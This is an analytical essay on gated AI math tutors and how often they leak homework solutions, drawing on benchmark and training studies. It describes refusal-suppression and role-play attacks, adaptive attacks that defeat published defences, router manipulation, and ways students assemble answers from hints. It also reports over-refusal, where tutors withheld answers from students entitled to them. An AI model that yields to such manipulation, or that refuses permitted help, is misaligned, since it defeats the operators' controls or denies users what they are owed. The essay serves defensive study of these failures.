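A gated tutor can leak in two ways when it should be teaching. The gate may wrongly select the solving branch, or it may select the teaching branch, which then gives the solution away. Let $e$ be the chance of a wrong selection, and $l$ the chance that the teaching branch leaks once the gate has selected it. If the solving branch always gives the solution, the leak rate is

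$$L = e + (1-e)\,l.$$

The factor $1-e$ is there because the teaching branch can only leak in the cases that reach it.

Suppose the gate is wrong 8% of the time. If the teaching branch leaks 1% of the time, the overall leak rate $L$ is 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.01, or about 9%. If the teaching branch leaks 90% of the time, $L$ is 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.9, or about 91%. In the first case, about nine in ten leaks come from the gate, so a better teaching prompt would hardly help. In the second, even a perfect gate would only lower $L$ to 90%.

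Even without an attack, $l$ is above zero. The tutors in *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) were told not to reveal the final answer, but it appeared in up to about 8% of hints from a small Llama model and about 2% from a larger one. That test detected only the exact answer. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) measured how much of the solution each piece of help disclosed, and found that models revealed all of it in 14.2% of cases, compared with 5.4% for people.

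*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) uses a stricter rule for training tutors, which counts a question as a leak if it names or performs the key step. Under that rule, the tutor leaks if it asks the second student, "What do you get if you divide the dot product by the squared length of *b*?"

### What SHAPE's scores suggest

The gated Opus 4.5 tutor leaked in 8.5% of cases with no attack, 6.3% under refusal suppression and 7.7% under role play. If the attacks had much effect on the teaching branch, they would have raised $l$ and therefore the leak rate. So most of these leaks probably have a cause that is present with or without an attack, most likely the step in which a model matches the problem to concepts.

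The leak rates of six other gated models also varied by less than six percentage points across the three conditions. One was GPT-5 nano, at 20% to 26%, so a steady leak rate isn't necessarily low.

Gemini 2.5 Pro gives a rough idea of how large $e$ is. With no attack, it leaked in 0.95% of cases without the gate and 7.75% with it. If its teaching branch leaked no more often than the ungated tutor did, then

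$$e \geq \frac{0.0775 - 0.0095}{1 - 0.0095} \approx 0.07.$$

This explanation doesn't fully account for how the gated models behaved without an attack, when all eleven gave the solution to every student entitled to it. SHAPE randomly marks concepts unrelated to the problem as known or unknown. If the models sometimes listed an unrelated concept as required, some of these students should have lacked it and been sent to the teaching branch. Perhaps the models leave out required concepts but almost never add unrelated ones.

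Another possibility is that the teaching branch sometimes gives the solution because it judges that the student needs no teaching. Zhao and colleagues say the branch uses the same tutoring prompt as the baseline, and that prompt would allow this. If this happens, some of Opus 4.5's leaks come from the branch and not the gate.

With the gate, Qwen3-8B's leak rate rose from 13% with no attack to 99% under role play. The attack must have affected the teaching branch, the concept-listing step, or both, but the total leak rate doesn't show which. If $e$ stayed at 13%, $l$ must have reached about 98%, but the total would be the same if both were about 88%.

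The listing step could fail because the role-play text tells the model to output only a final answer, and a weak model that complied would return no usable list of concepts. Zhao and colleagues mention retries and fallbacks for malformed output, but not which branch the router selects if these fail. If the software treated the failure as an empty list, the gate would open because the list would contain no concepts the student lacked. A safer design would select the teaching branch whenever the list is empty or unreadable.

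All of this is inference, because Zhao and colleagues report scores for the final replies, not the gate's decisions. To settle it, they would need to log the listed concepts, the missing concepts, the selected branch and the reply for each case. Among students whom the tutor should teach, these logs would show the share sent to the solving branch ($e$) and the share of the rest who still get the solution ($l$). They could also give the router the benchmark's own concept labels, which would make $e$ zero, and count how many of these students still get the solution.

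Kadir keeps a log of this kind. His main test used 480 attack sequences on 40 new problems. A majority of three automated judges flagged 42 sequences before his checks and 8 after. According to the log, seven of the eight were original leaks that got through, and a fixed reply caused the other. Six of the eight involved the same problem, which a developer could examine and fix.

The true number of leaks is probably higher. Three human raters examined a smaller sample, and at least two of them found leaks in 16 of 119 released replies. The automated majority caught only about a tenth of the leaks the human majority found.

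### The gate reads the attack

Because every model in SHAPE receives the student's whole message, one text can raise $e$ and $l$ together.

A developer can screen messages before they reach the gate, but strict screening also blocks some messages from honest students. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* compared several screens on the same 480 messages. The paper's own filters blocked no honest messages but let through 46% of the attacks. NeMo Guardrails, a general-purpose screening system, stopped every attack but blocked 16% of the honest messages.

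These figures come from a fixed set of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences, including stand-alone detectors, and got past most of them over 90% of the time. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) also found that defences did worse than their developers had reported, particularly against adapted attacks. None of the 12 defences was a tutoring gate, and few students would put in that much effort. But a gate's score against attacks not adapted to it probably overstates how well it would hold up against adapted ones.

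Routers that choose between models have the same weakness. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that crafted input could change which model a router selected, and could send a harmful request to a model with weaker safeguards. Its detector caught all the existing attacks tested, with an average false positive rate below 2.5%, but this doesn't show how well it would detect attacks designed to evade it.

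A more thorough remedy is to keep the student's message away from the gate. A teacher could register each exercise with the concepts it requires, and the software could look them up by exercise number. This would also keep the list of concepts the same between attempts. But it wouldn't work for problems the student pastes in from elsewhere, and getting help with those is one of the main reasons to use a language model as a tutor. The solving branch would also have to accept only the registered exercise, or a student could open an exercise she has mastered and paste in one she hasn't.

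### The teaching branch can still solve

Even if the gate correctly selects the teaching branch, that branch may have the solution in its context, or its prompt may let it reconsider whether to teach. Removing the solution and the option to reconsider should lower $l$, though a capable model can still work out ½*b* itself.

Another remedy is to check each draft before the student sees it. In tests by Zhao, Knežević and Käser, hand-written attacks got Qwen-32B to leak in 46% of dialogues, and adding a judge and a rewriting model cut this to 4%. For the smaller Qwen-7B, the same addition only cut the rate from 75% to 49%. They conclude that the defence depends on how well the model can recognise and repair a leaking reply, so it helps weaker tutors less.

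Checking for the final answer also doesn't stop students from piecing it together from hints. The simplest simulated attacker often stopped attacking and solved the problem by following the tutor's guidance, in 75% of dialogues with the basic Qwen-32B tutor and 76% with the version that checked drafts. Some of these dialogues may show successful teaching, and in others the tutor may have done most of the solving, but the figures don't separate the two.

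### The record may rest on the student's word

SHAPE's experiments keep the student's mastery state fixed, so they can't show what happens if she influences it. A real tutor has to update that state. If a language model marks projection as mastered because the student wrote "I get it now", she has changed the gate's decision without attacking the gate itself.

Even if the tutor updated the record only from graded work, students could copy that too. A supervised quiz is better evidence, but it takes time, and until the next quiz the tutor would keep teaching students things they have already learned.

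Research on choosing between AI agents suggests that relying on measured performance makes a system harder to manipulate, but is not a complete defence. *Linguistic Firewall* (2026) tested a router that selects agents by their measured behaviour instead of their self-descriptions. As the attacks grew stronger, their success rate against this router stayed between 55% and 63%, while against a comparison router it rose from 64% to over 86%.

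### Hints add up

A tutor can give away a solution even if no single reply contains it. It might tell a student the dot product on Monday and the squared length on Tuesday, so that she only has to divide. She could also ask for a fully worked practice problem that matches her homework except for the numbers. A gate that checks only the current conversation would miss both.

Muttineni, Narayan and David (2026), in *Leaks by Installments*, address this with a ledger, a record for each student of what the tutor has already disclosed about each problem. The software represents the solution as a graph $V$ of steps. Let $D$ be the steps whose values the tutor has disclosed, and $M$ the types of calculation it has demonstrated. The steps the student could now work out are the smallest set $C$ such that

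$$C = D \cup \{v \in V : t(v) \in M,\ \mathrm{parents}(v) \subseteq C\},$$

where $t(v)$ is the type of calculation in step $v$, and its parents are the steps it depends on. Before releasing a reply, the software works out what this set would become, $C'$. It withholds the reply if $C'$ includes the final answer. It also does so if

$$|C' \setminus S| > \tau\,|V \setminus S|.$$

Here $S$ is the set of steps the student has already completed correctly, and $\tau$ is a budget, normally one half. The student therefore must not be able to derive the final answer, or more than half of her remaining steps.

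The projection problem has three steps: the dot product, the squared length and the division. Suppose the student has done none of them. Stating the dot product gives her one step of the three, so the software allows it. Stating the squared length as well would give her two, so the software withholds it. The software also withholds a worked practice problem with different lengths. The practice problem reveals none of her homework values, but it demonstrates all three calculations, so she could then derive everything.

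Muttineni and colleagues tested this on two small models with 60 word problems. Gates that checked a single reply or a single session had no effect on leaks through practice problems. The ledger cut these leaks from 58% to 8% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 100% to 18% for Phi-3.5-mini.

The remaining leaks closely match the failures of the parser, the model that breaks problems into steps. It failed to match 18% of the practice problems to their originals. Without the gate, Phi-3.5-mini leaked on every practice problem, so its expected leak rate with the gate is 18%, the same as the measured rate. Qwen2.5-3B leaked on 58% without the gate, so its expected rate is 0.18 × 58%, or about 10%, close to the measured 8%.

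When students asked for one step at a time, the ledger was no better than a gate for single sessions, probably because the problems had only four steps. In a simulation with longer problems and twelve sessions, it reduced leaks through such requests from 34% to 25%. A student can avoid the ledger by using several accounts. A student who gets correct values from another chatbot can also make the ledger treat those steps as her own work.

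It's also debatable whether a worked practice problem is a leak. Kadir allows similar examples as a separate mode, and *The Assistance Dilemma* accepts demonstrations on a different example. A student who studies one and then solves her homework may have learned the method or just replaced the numbers, and we can't tell which from the ledger.

### Students can try again

A small leak rate can become a large one if a student keeps trying. The gated Opus 4.5 tutor leaks on about 8% of attempts. At that rate, the chance of at least one leak in ten attempts is $1 - 0.92^{10}$, or about 57%, if the attempts are independent, but it stays at 8% if the same problems leak every time. In an intermediate case, where 4% of problems always leak and the others leak about 4.2% of the time, the chance of a leak is still 8% for one attempt but rises to about 37% over ten.

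Whether retrying a problem can change the gate's decision depends partly on where the errors come from. If the gate uses a stored list of concepts that omits one, every student who lacks only that concept gets the solution, and retrying the same problem won't change the decision. SHAPE instead has a model generate the list each time, with a setting that allows its output to vary, so a second attempt might produce a different list. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* describes replies that also varied in ordinary use, with similar student questions sometimes getting a solution and sometimes guidance.

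Repeated attempts can also get past the ledger. In Muttineni and colleagues' simulation, a matcher that recognised 98% of practice problems still let 27% of attacks succeed over twelve sessions. They reduced this to 11% by matching more aggressively after each refusal. But the simulation assumed that each refusal would halve the chance of a miss, while a real parser might fail on the same kind of problem every time.

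A developer can also limit how often a student can try to get past the gate. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* proposes a cooldown after several blocked messages in a row, but its single-message tests couldn't measure the effect. An honest but confused student may also rephrase a question several times, so the developer would need a way to distinguish that student from an attacker.

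### What code and trusted data can guarantee

Defenders of gates can answer much of this by pointing out that a user's message can't change a decision that code makes from trusted data. A student may write a moving message about her deadline, but the code still compares a stored list with a record she can't edit. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) similarly advises that routers rely on trusted instructions and checked information, such as the account tier, rather than on what the user writes.

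Existing systems meet this condition only in part.

| System | What code decides from trusted data | What the user's text can still affect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAPE, by Zhao and colleagues | Whether the student has mastered the listed concepts | The list of concepts and the reply |
| Release control, by Kadir | Whether the student may have a full answer | The draft and the model that checks it |
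| Ledger, by Muttineni and colleagues | Which earlier disclosures count against the budget | The steps the parser identifies and the draft |
| Anthropic's access programmes | Whether the organisation may use Mythos | The classifiers' judgement of each request |
| Cached version of MWPTutor | The next move and the stored line | The answer that the code checks |

Among the tutors that write new replies, Kadir's comes closest to not giving way. In his tests, no false claim got past its permission check. He states that the check works only if the record is genuine, the reference solution is correct, the student cannot change the software, and every reply passes through the check.

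Even under those conditions, trusted data can only remove errors in the gate's selection. If $e$ is zero, the formula leaves $L = l$, so a student who can't influence the gate may still get the solution from the teaching branch. The cached version of MWPTutor avoids this only because no language model writes anything during the lesson.

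## How does gating compare with training the model to hold back?

Even when the gate selects correctly, a language model still writes the teaching reply. A developer can change how the model writes by training it, either on examples of good teaching or with rewards for teaching without giving the solution.

### Learning from teaching dialogues

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects dialogues that show the desired behaviour and adjusts the model's weights to make the tutor's lines more likely. MathDial contains such dialogues, in which real teachers help simulated students with maths problems. SocraticLM was fine-tuned on 35,000 dialogues generated by several language models working together. EduChat-R1 is a tutoring model fine-tuned from Qwen3.

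A model that imitates teachers also picks up their habits. *The Assistance Dilemma* notes that in one set of real tutoring sessions, about 29% of the tutors' moves gave the student an answer or solved part of the problem with the student.

Imitation can also make a model worse at maths. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B only on simulated dialogues that automated judges had accepted as good tutoring. Its score on a standard maths test fell from 75.4% to 66.0%. The fine-tuned model leaked the solution in 36.0% of test dialogues, compared with 29.3% for the original model with a tutoring prompt. One likely reason is that the model was trained on finished dialogues, and never on what followed from its own replies.

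### Rewarding a tutor for not telling

Reinforcement learning lets the tutor practise. For their system TutorRL, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had it tutor a simulated student, Llama-3.1-8B, on 10,000 maths problems. After each dialogue, the student attempts the problem $K$ times with the conversation still in view. Let $r_{\text{sol}}$ be the share of these attempts that are correct. Let $r_{\text{ped}}$ be 1 if every automated judge accepts the dialogue and 0 if any rejects it, either for leaking the solution or for being unhelpful. The reward is

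$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + \lambda\,(r_{\text{ped}} - 1),$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty for a rejected dialogue.

Suppose a student solves a problem 95% of the time when told the answer and 45% of the time when only taught. Without a penalty, the reward is 0.95 for telling and 0.45 for teaching. A penalty of $\lambda = 0.75$ lowers the reward for telling to 0.20, so teaching gets the higher reward. In general, telling gets the higher reward whenever it raises the solve rate by more than $\lambda$. A stricter version, called "hard", sets the reward to $-\lambda$ for every rejected dialogue, however well the student then does.

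| Tutor | Dialogues with a leak (%) | Rise in student's solve rate (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a prompt | 29.3 | 11.3 |
| Fine-tuned on accepted dialogues | 36.0 | 8.9 |
| TutorRL, λ = 0 | 89.5 | 36.2 |
| TutorRL, λ = 0.5 | 25.1 | 30.9 |
| TutorRL, λ = 0.75 | 10.6 | 25.3 |
| TutorRL, λ = 1.0 | 18.4 | 24.7 |
| TutorRL, λ = 1.25 | 15.1 | 29.1 |
| TutorRL, λ = 1.5 | 5.4 | 21.2 |
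| TutorRL, hard, λ = 1.0 | 5.3 | 12.6 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 0.9 | 4.3 |

The penalty clearly reduces leaks in this setting, but the leak rate is higher at 1.0 than at 0.75, which suggests that chance differences between training runs matter. The rises in solve rate are hard to interpret because a student who has been told the answer can copy it.

Any penalty above 1 ranks every accepted dialogue above every rejected one, since $r_{\text{sol}}$ can't exceed 1. Yet with a penalty of 1.25, the tutor leaked in 15.1% of dialogues. This may be because training simulates eight dialogues per problem and compares their rewards with each other. If the judges reject all eight, the penalty cancels out and only the differences in solve rate remain, so training favours whichever leak helped the student most. In the hard version, eight rejected dialogues all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing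 from them.

### When telling earns nothing

TutorRL has to balance two opposing goals because telling the student the answer raises $r_{\text{sol}}$. Its successor, EDUARDO, described in *The Assistance Dilemma*, is designed to remove that conflict. After the dialogue, the student gets a different problem of the same kind and sees only its own messages from the conversation. If the tutor had taught the projection problem, the test might use vectors of length 3.

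Let $p_{\text{pre}}$ be the student's chance of solving the new problem before the dialogue and $p_{\text{post}}$ the chance afterwards. When the student improves, the learning gain is

$$\Delta = \frac{p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}}}{1 - p_{\text{pre}}}.$$

A student who goes from 25% to 55% therefore gains 0.30 of a possible 0.75, which gives a score of 0.4. The tutor receives this score as its reward, reduced if it writes or thinks too much. But if a judge finds that the tutor made a factual error or gave away the solution, the tutor gets a fixed penalty instead. The paper calls these two checks "binary reward gates", but they operate only during training and don't select a response mode for a real student.

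The tutor kept giving away solutions even when doing so no longer earned it a reward. When the researchers removed the two checks from a small version, it gave away the solution in 61% of dialogues instead of 31%, with almost the same learning gain. The simulated student improved about equally whether it worked out the solution or copied it. The researchers conclude that a model doesn't unlearn a behaviour that isn't penalized. This comes from one training run at one model size, but it suggests that even with a good measure of learning, a tutor needs an explicit rule against giving away solutions.

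The benefit of training also depended on the starting model. Training cut the share of dialogues in which Qwen3-14B leaked the solution from 98% to 32%, but Qwen3.8-27B leaked in 9% both before and after training. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked in 5% with an ordinary prompt and no tutoring-specific training by the researchers. Newer models may therefore need less training to withhold solutions, at least from students like these, who weren't trying to extract an answer.

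Other recent rewards are broader. *PEARL* (2026) scores tutors on eight criteria, one of which is leak control, and takes the student's cognitive state into account. *Beyond Direct Answering* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning reduced the leak rate from 30% to 13.3%, but the test had only 30 questions, so this is a drop from nine leaks to four.

### How general-purpose models learn to refuse or answer in part

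Developers of general-purpose models use related methods to handle harmful requests. OpenAI introduced one, deliberative alignment, in December 2024. A model with the safety rules in its prompt writes out how they apply to various requests. The developers keep the good examples, remove the rules from the prompts, and train the model on the edited examples so that it learns to recall the rules itself. Reinforcement learning follows, with a judge that has access to the rules.

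The trained model then reasons about the rules before it replies. Like the reasoning tutor of Zhao, Knežević and Käser, it has no gate, but unlike that tutor, it has learned from training what to reason about.

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, scores the model's reply itself, whereas earlier refusal training largely taught models to either answer a request or refuse it. A reply that breaks the rules scores badly however useful it is, and other replies score higher the more helpful they are. The model can therefore explain the general principle behind a risky procedure but leave out the details someone would need to carry it out.

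Such a partial answer is similar to a tutor's hint. A gate with only two modes, answer and refuse, can't make this adjustment, but one with more modes could select a partial answer and leave its wording to the branch.

### Qwen3, trained or gated

SHAPE allows a comparison of training and gating on related models. Zhao and colleagues tested EduChat-R1, which is fine-tuned from Qwen3, and gated Qwen3 models of the same sizes. They don't compare the two directly, so the comparison and calculations below are not theirs. All scores are percentages, and the gap is the share of students entitled to the solution who got it minus the share of students who should have been taught instead but got the solution.

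| Tutor | Safety, no attack | Helpfulness, no attack | Gap, no attack | Safety, refusal suppression | Safety, role play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, ungated | 90.26 | 46.93 | 37.2 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| EduChat-R1-8B, trained | 21.77 | 84.91 | 6.7 | 12.93 | 27.89 |
| Qwen3-8B, gated | 86.62 | 100.00 | 86.6 | 3.52 | 1.41 |
| Qwen3-32B, ungated | 63.42 | 58.10 | 21.5 | 1.66 | 1.90 |
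| EduChat-R1-32B, trained | 89.12 | 20.75 | 9.9 | 6.80 | 6.12 |
| Qwen3-32B, gated | 86.62 | 100.00 | 86.6 | 15.49 | 7.04 |

With no attack, the gate is much better at distinguishing students who are entitled to the solution from those who are not. The smaller trained model gives the solution to nearly everyone, and the larger one withholds it from nearly everyone. Neither treats the two groups differently enough to rule out chance. The larger trained model has a high safety score, 89.12%, but it also refused about four in five of the students who had mastered everything.

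Under attack, the smaller trained model withheld the solution from more of the students who should have been taught than the gated model did, and the difference under role play is far too large to be chance. However, under role play it withheld the solution from about 28% of these students and also from about 28% of those entitled to it (its helpfulness was 71.70%), so its holding back did not depend on what the student knew. The gated model also barely distinguished between the two groups under this attack, because it gave nearly everyone the solution.

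Zhao and colleagues also found that most of the smaller trained model's safe replies were in Chinese, while its replies to successful attacks were always in English. They suspect that its fine-tuning data was mainly Chinese and that the model fell back on patterns from that data. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning could improve safety. It could, but a student who writes in English may not learn anything from a question in Chinese. Under role play, the model withheld the solution from 41 students, but only 13 of them got a reply that taught a missing concept.

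At the larger size, the gated model did better than the trained model under refusal suppression. Under role play there was no real difference, since the reported percentages correspond to 9 of 147 cases for the trained model and 10 of 142 for the gated one. The different denominators also show that the two approaches were tested on different random draws of students and questions. Neither approach made a Qwen3 model of these sizes safe against a student with a good attack prompt.

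SocraticLM did worse still in SHAPE, withholding the solution in only 4.76% of cases when students simply asked for it.

### TutorRL and its base model under attack

The multi-turn tests by Zhao, Knežević and Käser give a closer comparison because they include both TutorRL-7B and the model it was trained from, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They also include the base model with two defences, a check that rewrites leaking drafts and an instruction to reason before replying. The table gives the percentage of dialogues in which the tutor leaked.

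| Attacker | Base model | TutorRL-7B | Base model with draft check | Base model with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted student model | 14 | 17 | 6 | 8 |
| Attacks a model wrote in advance | 65 | 61 | 39 | 6 |
| Hand-written attacks | 75 | 75 | 49 | 22 |
| Fine-tuned student model | 82 | 83 | 61 | 38 |

Training made almost no difference to whether the tutor eventually leaked the solution, but it delayed the leak. Against the fine-tuned attacker, TutorRL lasted an average of 8.65 turns before leaking, compared with 6.30 for the base model. This delay could still help with a student who soon stops asking for the solution, though the draft check delayed leaks slightly longer.

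The most likely explanation is that TutorRL practised with a simulated student that tried to solve the problem, sometimes badly, and wasn't instructed to beg, mislead or invent reasons for the tutor to reveal the answer. TutorRL therefore learned to withhold solutions from students who mostly weren't demanding them. *Jailbroken* described the same kind of failure when harmful requests fell outside the range of a model's safety tuning.

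Training against attackers might fix this. The base model leaks to the fine-tuned attacker in 82% of dialogues. If dialogues were independent, all eight in a training group would leak only about $0.82^8$, or 20%, of the time. The other groups would contain at least one dialogue without a leak, which the penalty could help reinforce. The tutor might still learn to resist only that attacker's techniques.

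SocraticLM and a model fine-tuned on MathDial don't look stronger. Each leaked in 70% of dialogues with the fine-tuned attacker, and SocraticLM leaked after fewer than three turns on average. We can't tell from these figures how much the training helped without results for the original models.

The leak rates also depend heavily on the test. *The Assistance Dilemma* reports leaks in 83% of TutorRL's dialogues with no attacker, and in 93% for its base model. In the original study, every version trained with a penalty leaked in about a quarter of dialogues or fewer. The newer study uses a stricter definition of a leak and a different judge, which may account for much of the difference. In both later studies, TutorRL's leak rate stayed close to its base model's.

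### Why a gated tutor needs training too

A gate can select the teaching branch, but the model in that branch still has to follow its instructions, which models learn to do through training. In the formula $L = e + (1-e)\,l$, a better gate lowers $e$, the rate of wrong selections, while training can lower $l$, the teaching branch's own leak rate.

A gate can give the solution to a student who has mastered the material and should get it, but the rewards used to train TutorRL and EDUARDO make no such exception. They penalise every leaked solution, so these tutors learn to withhold solutions from everyone. A developer could put a student's record in the prompt and reward the tutor for using it, but the model would still decide whether to give the solution while writing the reply.

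This suggests combining the two approaches. A gate could, for example, send students who are entitled to the solution to ordinary Qwen3-32B and the rest to EduChat-R1-32B. Refusing entitled students is a serious fault in a tutor that works alone, but it would hardly matter in EduChat-R1-32B if the gate sent those students to the other model. With a perfect gate and no attack, such a system might keep the trained model's 89% safety score while giving nearly every entitled student the solution. Without an attack, the trained model leaked in 10.88% of the cases where it should have taught. If the gate wrongly chose the solving model in 7% of these cases, the combined leak rate would be 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.1088, or about 17%.

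No published study seems to have tested a dedicated tutoring model inside a gate. The comparison of TutorRL with its base model comes close. It tested the fine-tuned attacker against the base model, the base model with a draft check, and TutorRL, but not against TutorRL with a draft check. If the check prevented the same share of leaks as it did for the base model, the leak rate would be 0.83 × 61/82, or about 62%. It could be higher if TutorRL's leaks are subtler, or lower if its replies are easier to repair.

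Some existing tests partly combine the two approaches. Kadir notes that Google has built LearnLM's capabilities into Gemini since version 2.5, so the gated Gemini models in SHAPE and in his own experiments probably had some training as tutors. On 599 fixed prompts to a Gemini 3.5 tutor, his full set of checks cut the replies that most judges flagged as leaks from 181 to 14, though it replaced 505 replies with fixed text. There was no version of the model without LearnLM training for comparison. *Beyond Direct Answering* includes a trained tutor with restrictions on the terms it can use while writing, but these restrictions don't select a response mode.

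The evidence that gating and training work together is stronger for harmful requests. Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which already had safety tuning, with and without Constitutional Classifiers. Far fewer attacks succeeded with the classifiers, which shows that a gate can add protection to a trained model.

### Changing the rules or the model

A school might decide that students can see full solutions once the homework deadline has passed. If the gate is written as code, a developer can add that rule in a few lines, test it, and apply it to every student the same day. Classifier gates are less flexible, since changing their rules can mean producing new data and retraining the classifier, as Anthropic did for biology. Even then, the main model stays unchanged.

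A trained tutor may not respond much to new instructions. *The Assistance Dilemma* reports that a prompt telling EDUARDO how a benchmark would grade it barely changed its mix of teaching moves, while the same prompt changed its base model's mix a lot. EDUARDO's grades did improve, so the prompt had some effect. But training had removed one useful move, setting the student independent work, because it had no benefit within a single practice problem. A teacher who wanted that move back might need to retrain the model.

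A tutor whose behavior barely changes with the operator's prompt might also be harder for a student to manipulate, but the study didn't test this.

When a better model comes out, a developer can keep the gate and replace the model behind it, though the leak rate may change, since it varied considerably between models in SHAPE. A developer who relies on training has to train the new model as well. EDUARDO's method worked without changes on models from 4 to 27 billion parameters, but each needed its own training run. For TutorRL, one pass through the 10,000 problems requires simulating 80,000 dialogues. Developers who can reach a proprietary model only through an API often can't train it this way, but they can still add a gate because it doesn't require access to the weights.

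### Auditing the decision

Suppose a parent complains that a tutor did her son's homework. With a gate, the school can look up which concepts the gate marked as required for the problem, what the student's record contained, and which branch produced the reply. Kadir's log also links its entries cryptographically, so later changes can be detected. A reviewer can tell whether the student's record was wrong, a check missed something, or the model did not follow its instructions.

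A tutor trained to hold back makes no separate decision that the school can look up. The school can read the conversation and estimate how often similar ones go wrong. Some versions of TutorRL write a plan that the student doesn't see. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues point out that people can inspect this plan, though the model can still depart from it.

An audit trail lets a developer find and fix one faulty concept list without retraining the tutor, which might change its behaviour elsewhere, though it doesn't ensure that the decisions are right.

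### Models that anyone can download

A gate outside the model protects only people who use the system through that gate. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without it. Training has an advantage here because its effects are stored in the weights, but anyone with the weights can also train the model further.

Further training can strongly change this behaviour. TutorRL's method otherwise reduced leaks, but with the penalty set to zero it raised the base model's leak rate from 29.3% to 89.5%. Someone could use a similar reward to undo a tutor's restraint. Training can also weaken restraint by accident, since EduChat-R1-8B withheld solutions far less often than ordinary Qwen3-8B when nobody attacked it.

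This rarely matters for tutoring, because a student who can download and run a model can choose one that was never trained to withhold homework answers. It matters much more for dangerous capabilities, where the downloaded model may be the only one with the relevant knowledge. The developer can't rely on an external gate in that case, and safety tuning may only delay someone who is prepared to retrain the model.

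### Cases nobody planned for

Gates based on explicit rules can fail abruptly on inputs the rules don't cover. SHAPE's gate chooses concepts from a linear algebra vocabulary. If a student asks about probability, the model has to pick a concept from that list, and the gate may open because she has mastered that concept. A developer can reduce this risk by allowing "none of these" as an output and selecting the teaching branch when it appears.

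A trained model can adapt to situations that nobody described. EDUARDO wasn't explicitly rewarded for asking students to justify their reasoning, yet the share of its moves that did so rose from 9.0% to 21.8%. It also did well in simulated tutoring sessions with a student model it hadn't trained with. But it is hard to predict which habits will carry over. TutorRL mostly stopped holding back when a student persisted, and the smaller EduChat-R1 often held back but replied in the wrong language. A developer can list the cases a coded rule doesn't cover, but may only be able to find a trained model's gaps by testing it.

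## What does a gate cost honest users, and does withholding answers help them?

A gate can fail honest users by withholding answers they should get. In SHAPE, though, tutors withheld such answers far more often without the gate. When students who had mastered every required concept simply asked for the solution, ungated Qwen3-80B gave it to 1.12% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 17.88% and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 38.55%. With the gate, all eleven models gave it to every such student.

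Zhao and colleagues attribute scores like these to over-refusal, in which a model refuses to give answers no matter who asks. Some models seem to have followed the baseline prompt's ban on direct answers but ignored its exception for students who have mastered the material. With the gate, code applies the exception before the model writes anything.

Some ungated tutors also gave honest students a reason to attack. When students added the refusal suppression text to the question, ungated Qwen3-80B gave the solution to every entitled student, and ungated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave it to 86.03%. With the gate, an attack gains these students nothing and can make the answer worse. Gated Qwen3-80B's solutions were correct 96.55% of the time when students just asked, but 60.34% under refusal suppression, perhaps because that text requires a final answer with little explanation.

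### Weighing refusals against leaks

Against these gains stands the safety that most models lost when nobody attacked. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 6.80 points of safety and gained only 1.68 points of helpfulness. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many students are entitled to the solution. If their share is $p$, the gate increases the proportion of students who get the right kind of reply when

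$$1.68\,p > 6.80\,(1-p),$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 80%. The table gives the same calculation for six models, all without an attack.

| Model | Change in helpfulness (points) | Change in safety (points) | Gate helps overall if entitled share exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +61.45 | −4.20 | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +82.12 | −6.34 | 7% |
| Qwen3-80B | +98.88 | −8.44 | 8% |
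| GPT-5 nano | +15.08 | −15.89 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.68 | −6.80 | 80% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.00 | −8.15 | never |

About 20% of the pairs in the full benchmark describe a student entitled to the answer. With that mix, the gate improves the first three models' decisions and worsens the other three's. This calculation weights a refusal and a leak equally, but a school might not. A needless quiz takes a few minutes of a student's time, while a leak can end the exercise for a student who needed it.

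The perfect helpfulness scores also depend on an error-free mastery state. Suppose each concept a student has mastered has an independent 5% chance of being missing from the record. For a problem with three concepts, all three would appear with probability 0.95³, or about 86%, so the gate would wrongly send about 14% of entitled students to the teaching branch. The ungated baseline uses the same record, but its model can also consider what the student says.

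The gate costs little to run. Zhao and colleagues report that the gated tutor used an average of 1,135 tokens per turn, about 20% more than the baseline's 943. The student may notice the delay more than the developer notices the cost, because the reply can't start until a separate model call has finished listing the concepts.

### The safety margin

Developers of general-purpose models have a reason to accept more false positives, since missing one harmful request could do far more damage than leaking a homework answer. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably benign but not clearly safe, and calls this band the safety margin. The company made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

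The margin also limits the damage from a jailbreak. If an attacker gets slightly past the classifier's boundary, the requests that get through are mostly ones that were unlikely to be harmful anyway. Anthropic says the June 2026 bypass was of this kind. The retrained classifier therefore flags honest programmers more often to close a gap that, by Anthropic's own account, had exposed little of value to an attacker.

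The margin was especially wide in biology, where Anthropic blocked almost all queries when it launched Fable 5. The company says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it refined the classifier. It knew the block would frustrate legitimate researchers, partly because good and bad uses of biology can involve the same materials. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom.

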